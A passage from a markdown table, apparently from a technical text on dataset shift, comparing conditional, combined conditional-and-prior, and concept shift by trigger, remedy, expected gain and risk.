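| Conditional | New instrument or style, similar cases and class proportions; mixture check usually fails | Alignment, preferably with a known form of distortion | 16 points in the most favourable simulation, often none in practice | High if several mappings fit the inputs |
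| Conditional and prior together | New instrument and a known change in prevalence | Adaptation with balanced sampling and corrected class proportions | Often 2 to 10 points over the same method without the corrections | Moderate; high if alignment ignores the class proportions |
| Concept, with a changed labelling rule | Documents or target labels; the inputs may look the same | New labels, or a documented conversion between the rules | None from unlabelled inputs alone | High, because nothing in the inputs shows which predictions to change |
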